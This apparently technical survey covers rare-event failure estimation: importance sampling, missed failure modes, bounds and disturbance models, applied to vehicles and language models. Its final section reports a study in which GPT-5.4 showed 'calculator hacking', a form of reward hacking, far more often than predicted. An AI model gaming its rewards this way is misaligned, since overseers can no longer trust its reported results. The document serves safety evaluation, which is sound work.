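*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how the highest risk from any single query grows with the number of queries. It uses the largest values of $\mu(c)$ in a test set. The value that 1% of queries exceed is roughly the highest to expect among 100 queries, and the value that 0.01% exceed is roughly the highest to expect among 10,000. The forecast extends this trend to far more queries than the test set contains.

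Suppose that 1% of test queries have a failure probability above $10^{-5}$ and 0.1% have one above $10^{-4}$. If the trend continues, one query in 100,000 has a failure probability above 1%. But the trend may not continue, and it doesn't reflect kinds of queries missing from the test set. The forecast also needs the failure probability $\mu(c)$ of every test query. According to Angell and colleagues, estimating these by sampling took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful output instead.

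Angell and colleagues use their own estimates of $\mu(c)$ instead. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of queries exceed $\tau$, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 new queries will. They estimated $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests, and the forecasts closely matched the results on the other 70%. This was an easy test, however. If they split the rewordings at random, nearly every original request with rewordings in the second group also had some in the first, so only the wording was new.

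### Long agent runs

None of these experiments estimated a failure probability for a long run of an agent that uses tools. Yang and colleagues' outputs had at most 50 tokens and Dorman and colleagues' had 100. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They also give a formula for conversations of several turns with a simulated user, but they didn't test it.

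Long outputs cause weight degeneracy, and the tokens in an agent's reasoning count toward the length. If the average squared ratio is 1.01 at each token, the mean square weight is 1.6 after 50 tokens but about 21,000 after 1,000. Switching back to the original model early in the run avoids this if the first few tokens decide the outcome, as they often do when a model either refuses a request or begins to comply. It helps much less if an agent goes wrong after hours of ordinary work.

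Methods that copy unfinished runs avoid the product of ratios. With an agent, however, the text is only part of the state, so the tester must also restore the files, databases and websites that the agent has changed.

A suitable score is also hard to find. Yang and colleagues suggest training the proposal on a necessary condition for the failure, such as issuing a delete command, and using the indicator to identify which runs count as failures. They have tried this only with tokens. When they trained a copy to produce one token, the errors grew as they added other tokens to the event's requirements.

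## Sources of error in a failure probability estimate

Programs that estimate a failure probability usually also report a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the tester repeated the sampling. The standard error is computed from the same runs as the estimate, so if those runs miss a failure mode, both numbers can be far too low. It also doesn't account for errors in the disturbance model or the simulator.

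### A missing failure mode leaves no trace in the sample

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one disturbance. After rescaling, the disturbance is a standard Gaussian, and the system fails if the disturbance is above 4 or below −4.04. The failure probability is $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$, and the lower side accounts for 46% of it. If the tester knows only about the upper side and draws 1,000 runs from a Gaussian centred on 4, about 500 of them fail, and the estimate is close to $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 46% too low.

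The usual diagnostics do not reveal the problem. The apparent relative error is 7%, and the effective sample size is about 180 equally weighted failures. The true relative variance is about $10^{15}$, because a failure on the lower side would have a weight of at least 30 billion. But the proposal produces such a failure with a probability of only $4.4 \times 10^{-16}$ per run, so even a billion runs would almost certainly contain none. The effective sample size stays high because it is calculated only from the runs in the sample.

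Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. If the proposal is centred on one of two such modes, the estimate very probably settles near the probability of that mode alone, with a small apparent error, even though the estimator is unbiased. The underestimate can be much worse than 46%. If the lower limit were −3 instead of −4.04, the same proposal would give the same estimate and apparent error, but the estimate would be 44 times too low.

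Bai and colleagues argue that missing a mode often does little harm. When disturbances have light tails, as Gaussians do, the most likely mode tends to account for a growing share of failures as failures become rarer. They tested this on a random walk that fails if it crosses a limit at any of ten steps, using a proposal that targeted only the most likely way to cross. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 89% and 95% of the time, for failure probabilities from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ down to $6 \times 10^{-26}$. When the walk could also fail by crossing a limit in the opposite direction, the estimates were about half the true value, which Bai and colleagues consider a good estimate of the order of magnitude.

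Their argument matters because a tester may be unable to find every mode. For a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, a week of computation found 100 important failure points, but not all of them. The argument assumes, however, that the tester has found the likeliest mode, which a search of a black box can't guarantee.

Helal and Elvira found that the bias of the two methods they compared with their own tended to grow as failures became rarer and as the number of samples fell. The bias is therefore likely to be largest when failures are so rare that checking the estimate by counting them would take too many simulations.

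### Checks and what they cost

The most direct check is to add ordinary runs, with disturbances drawn from the disturbance model. If $M$ such runs contain no failure of a new kind, the combined probability of the missing kinds is below about $3/M$, with 95% confidence. In the example with a lower limit of −3, about 2,200 runs would probably reveal the missing mode. With a limit of −4.04, it would take 112,000. Ordinary runs can therefore find a large omission with little computation, but ruling out a missing mode with a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes three billion of them.

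A defensive mixture with a broad component can find a missing mode sooner. If the tester draws 10% of the 1,000 runs from a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4, about 16 runs land below −4.04. Gao and Karniadakis (2025) describe a similar method in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*. They add a heavy-tailed distribution, whose density falls slowly far from the centre, to the proposal and reduce its share of the samples as the proposal adapts. The method also starts with about 20 components and deletes redundant ones, so the tester doesn't have to guess the number of modes. Like other broad proposals, a defensive mixture works less well when a run has hundreds of disturbances.

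Another option is to train the proposal several times from different random starts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding the missing mode, ten attempts still miss it 11% of the time and take ten times the computation. Attempts that share a misleading score may all miss it. Agreement between the estimates is also weak evidence that no mode is missing. The pendulum is equally likely to fall to either side, so a proposal that finds only left falls and one that finds only right falls give the same wrong estimate. Comparing the failures they found would reveal the problem.

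The tester can also lower the failure threshold until counting becomes practical, then compare the two methods there. If the limits in Bai and colleagues' example are 2 and −2.02, counting with 10,000 runs gives about 0.044, while a proposal centred on 2 usually gives about 0.023. The difference is large enough to make it obvious that the proposal missed the failures below −2.02.

This check works only if the same modes matter at both thresholds. In the random walk, failures other than the most likely kind made up 26% of the total at a failure probability of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, but 15% at $9 \times 10^{-8}$. A less likely mode's share can also grow as failures become rarer. Suppose a hardware fault causes failures with probability $10^{-7}$ at any threshold, while sensor noise causes them with probability $10^{-3}$ at one threshold and $10^{-8}$ at the other. The fault then causes one failure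 in 10,000 at the first threshold and 91% of failures at the second, so the earlier comparison would provide almost no information about most failures at the second threshold.

### An upper limit that allows for missing modes

A finite-sample bound is an upper limit that holds with a stated confidence for the number of runs made. Dietrich and colleagues derived one for viable initial sets, the starting conditions from which a controller should meet its requirement. Engineers often compute such a set from a simplified model. The bound limits how often a start from the set leads to a failure in a more detailed simulator.

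The method assumes that the starts are independent draws, that the tester can calculate their density under both the original distribution and the proposal, and that the simulator labels every failure correctly. Because a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the starts comes from the original distribution, the weighted indicators are at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. Dividing them by this maximum puts them between 0 and 1, so the tester can apply the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance.

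In the formula given earlier, the upper limit is the estimate plus two margins. The first depends on the sample variance, which can be misleadingly small. The second depends only on the number of runs, the confidence and $\alpha$, and it protects against missing modes. In the example with limits of 4 and −4.04, 1,000 runs with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 95% confidence give a second margin of 0.017, so the upper limit is valid but about 300 times the true failure probability. A million runs reduce this margin to $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$. However, half of those runs come from the original distribution and would contain about 13 failures on the lower side, so ordinary sampling would probably have found the missing mode by the time the limit became tight.

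In the braking-car test, where the failure probability was 0.00845, the gap between the limit and the true value shrank roughly as $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for counting. The faster rate can't continue indefinitely, because the first margin shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$ unless the variance is zero.

Dietrich and colleagues also tested the method on a drone that has 12 state variables and must stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and a confidence of 99.9999%, the method gave an upper limit of 0.0138 on the failure probability. Counting failures gave a limit of 0.0143, and the reference value was 0.0137. The proposal's learned failure region left out some failures, but the method's limit was still valid. Both systems fail in about 1% of runs, so the tests don't show how useful the method is for rare failures.

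### An upper limit from runs that are known to be safe

Arief and colleagues avoid the many runs that ordinary sampling needs by assuming that making a disturbance more extreme can never turn a failure into a safe run, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. If a run is safe, every milder run must then be safe too. The tester can treat all runs not shown to be safe as possible failures and calculate their total probability, which can't be lower than $\mu$.

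The system with five sensor readings has this property, because an extra dropout never prevents a failure. If 11011 is safe, so are all 16 sequences in which the third reading arrives. The table shows how the upper limit falls as the tester adds safe runs:

| Safe run added | Sequences that might still fail | Upper limit on $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11011 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 10110 | 12 | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
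| 01101 | 9 | $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 10101 | 8 | $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Four well-chosen runs, none of which fails, are enough for the limit to equal the exact failure probability. But the limit depends on the assumption that extra dropouts never prevent a failure, and it can be wrong if they do. For example, if a dropout at the first reading makes the controller switch to a backup sensor, 11011 could be safe even though 00011 fails.

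When disturbances are continuous, the region that the safe runs prove safe has a jagged boundary with many corners. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then adjust its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the proven region. They use importance sampling to estimate the probability of everything else, without running the system again. The network, unlike the system, is small enough to analyse, so they can use an optimiser to find all of its important failure points and place part of the proposal distribution at each one.

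In a two-dimensional test with a failure probability of $4.1 \times 10^{-24}$, the cross-entropy method with one Gaussian gave about half the true value, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The true value lay between the new method's upper and lower limits. In another test, where failures surround the origin in five dimensions, the cross-entropy method underestimated the failure probability even with 75 Gaussians.

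In the driving test, one car followed another whose driver changed the throttle at random 15 times in a minute. Arief and colleagues calculate that their method could check whether the crash probability is below $10^{-8}$ in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for counting crashes. Ordinary simulation found no crashes, so there was no reference value to confirm the method's limits on the probability. The evidence for the method's assumption was a set of plots in which two of the first five throttle changes varied at a time, which can't rule out exceptions among all 15.

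The method also becomes less useful as the number of disturbances grows. The theorem on how loose the upper limit can be includes a term that shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ runs and $d$ disturbances. With 15 disturbances, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many runs. Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, lists loose limits in high dimensions as a weakness and recommends the method only when an upper limit is enough. He adds that it may be hard to guarantee that the learned region contains every failure.

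### The tails of the disturbance model

All of these methods estimate the failure probability under the disturbance model, $p$. The data and expert judgement used to build this model are least reliable for the unusual disturbances that cause rare failures. For example, a record of 10,000 sensor errors contains about ten from the most extreme 0.1% and probably none from the most extreme 0.001%, so the shape of the distribution beyond the recorded errors is an assumption.

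In the sensor example, failure requires three dropouts, so errors in the dropout rate multiply. Doubling the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 gives

$$\mu = 0.02^3 \times (1 + 2 \times 0.98) = 2.37 \times 10^{-5}$$

which is about eight times the original value. Dependence between readings can matter far more. Suppose a dropout still begins with probability 0.01 after a reading that arrives, but another dropout follows it with probability 0.5, perhaps because a loose cable stays loose for a while. Three consecutive dropouts can begin at reading 1, 2 or 3, so

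$$\mu = 0.01 \times 0.5^2 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.985) = 0.0074$$

The last two numbers in brackets are the probabilities that the preceding reading arrives. The result is about 2,500 times the original failure probability.

Part of this increase comes from a higher overall dropout rate, which is now about 2% in a long run. But if dropouts begin less often, so that 1% of readings drop out overall, $\mu$ is still 0.005. A tester who measures only the average dropout rate can't distinguish a system that fails three times in a million runs from one that fails five times in a thousand.

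Data on consecutive readings would help detect dependence between dropouts. In 10,000 readings with about 100 dropouts, a follow-on probability of 0.5 would produce about 50 consecutive pairs, which would be easy to notice. Weaker dependence is harder to detect. If the tester sees one pair, as expected when dropouts are independent, the 95% upper limit on the follow-on probability is about 4.7%. At that limit, $\mu$ is 22 times its value with independent dropouts. This calculation also assumes that a third dropout is no more likely after two than a second is after one, and the record probably contains no runs of three with which to check that.

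Continuous errors have the same problem. Suppose a position error has a standard deviation of 2 metres at each of 50 steps, and a collision requires an average error of more than 1 metre. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the probability is about $2 \times 10^{-4}$. If the same error persists throughout the run, the probability is 31%, even though the distribution at each step is the same.

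### Allowing for a wrong disturbance model

One response is to use a deliberately pessimistic model, as Warner and colleagues did by treating their noise model as the worst that a safety specification would allow. The resulting bound on the failure probability can be wrong if errors persist, because a sensor can meet a limit of 1% dropouts overall and still produce most of them in long bursts. A stronger specification would limit the dropout probability at every step to 1%, whatever happened earlier in the run. For the five-reading system, this guarantees that $\mu$ is at most $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$, because extra dropouts never make the system safer. Verifying it requires data on what happens after a dropout, which are harder to collect than data on the average rate.

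A tester can also try several disturbance models without repeating the simulations. If the runs came from a proposal $q$, replacing $p$ with another model $p'$ changes only the weights:

$$\hat{\mu}' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p'(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau_i)\ge\gamma\}$$

Take the earlier proposal for the sensor system, which drops every reading with probability 0.5. The same 940 runs can serve all three models:

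| Disturbance model | Failure probability | Relative error with 940 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent dropouts, rate 0.01 | $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$ | 10% |
| Independent dropouts, rate 0.02 | $2.37 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10% |
| Follow-on probability 0.5 | 0.0074 | 8% |

Reweighting works well here because the proposal produces all 32 sequences equally often. A proposal trained on independent position errors might almost never generate a constant offset. Reweighting its runs for a model with persistent errors would then miss the most important failures, and the tester would need new runs. Reweighting also shows only the effects of the alternative models that the tester considers.

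A more cautious approach is to report the highest failure probability over a set of plausible models. In the sensor example, 100 dropouts in 10,000 readings give a 95% interval for the dropout rate of about 0.0081 to 0.0122. Combining the top of this range with a follow-on probability of 4.7% gives a worst case of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 27 times the original estimate. This worst case is still useful because the set contains only models of a particular form.

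Much broader sets quickly become useless. If the tester knows only that the probability of any event differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the true model and the assumed one, the worst-case failure probability is as high as $\mu + \varepsilon$. To support a claim of $10^{-6}$ this way, the tester would need to know the distribution of entire runs to within one part in a million. Limiting the density ratio at each step doesn't help much. If the true density may be 10% higher than the assumed one at each of 200 steps, the density of a run may be $1.1^{200}$, or 190 million, times higher. A useful worst case therefore depends on specific knowledge, such as how long a loose cable usually stays loose.

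### The simulator, the requirement and later updates

Even with the right disturbances, a simulated run may end differently from a real one. The simulated failure probability can therefore be off by as much as the probability that the two outcomes disagree. If engineers reproduce 1,000 simulated runs on a test track and the outcomes match every time, the 95% upper limit on the rate of disagreement is still 0.3%, which is 3,000 times a failure probability of $10^{-6}$. Agreement on ordinary runs is also weak evidence of agreement in the moments before a crash, when tyres slide and sensors receive unusual inputs.

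The estimate also covers only what the tester defined as a failure. In the truck test, that was a collision with the vehicle cutting in. If the truck avoided that collision by braking so hard that a third vehicle hit it from behind, the run would count as safe. A precise estimate for one kind of failure can therefore leave out frequent failures of another kind.

Corso and colleagues assume that the system and its environment stay fixed. A software update, a new sensor or a change in traffic can break this assumption. If 100,000 ordinary runs end the same way when replayed on the updated system, the update changes at most about 0.003% of outcomes, with 95% confidence. But if the old failure probability was $10^{-6}$, the new one could still be 30 times higher. The tester can reuse the old proposal to estimate the new failure probability, but that proposal may miss failure modes that the update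 introduced.

### Predicted and observed rates for language models

Comparing predictions with real failure rates requires a system that people use often enough to produce many failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made this comparison at OpenAI using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

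The estimate comes from ordinary counting with a disturbance model built from real data, so weights aren't a source of error. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. A high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias, because predictions that were always a third of the observed rate would still have a correlation of 1.

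The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model). The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000 conversations, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in actual use, so any systematic difference had to come from the test environment, such as tools that behaved differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

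The change in conversations between releases mattered less, but rates also varied within a single release, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives the model may explain some of this variation. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead of OpenAI's own data, the predictions were weaker but still informative.

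For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a forecast matters most. Across releases, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tested with prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test.

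The observed rates are also an imperfect reference. The same language model judged the replies before and after release, so any misbehaviour it consistently overlooked would be missing from both rates. The data exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. The rates for those conversations could be different.
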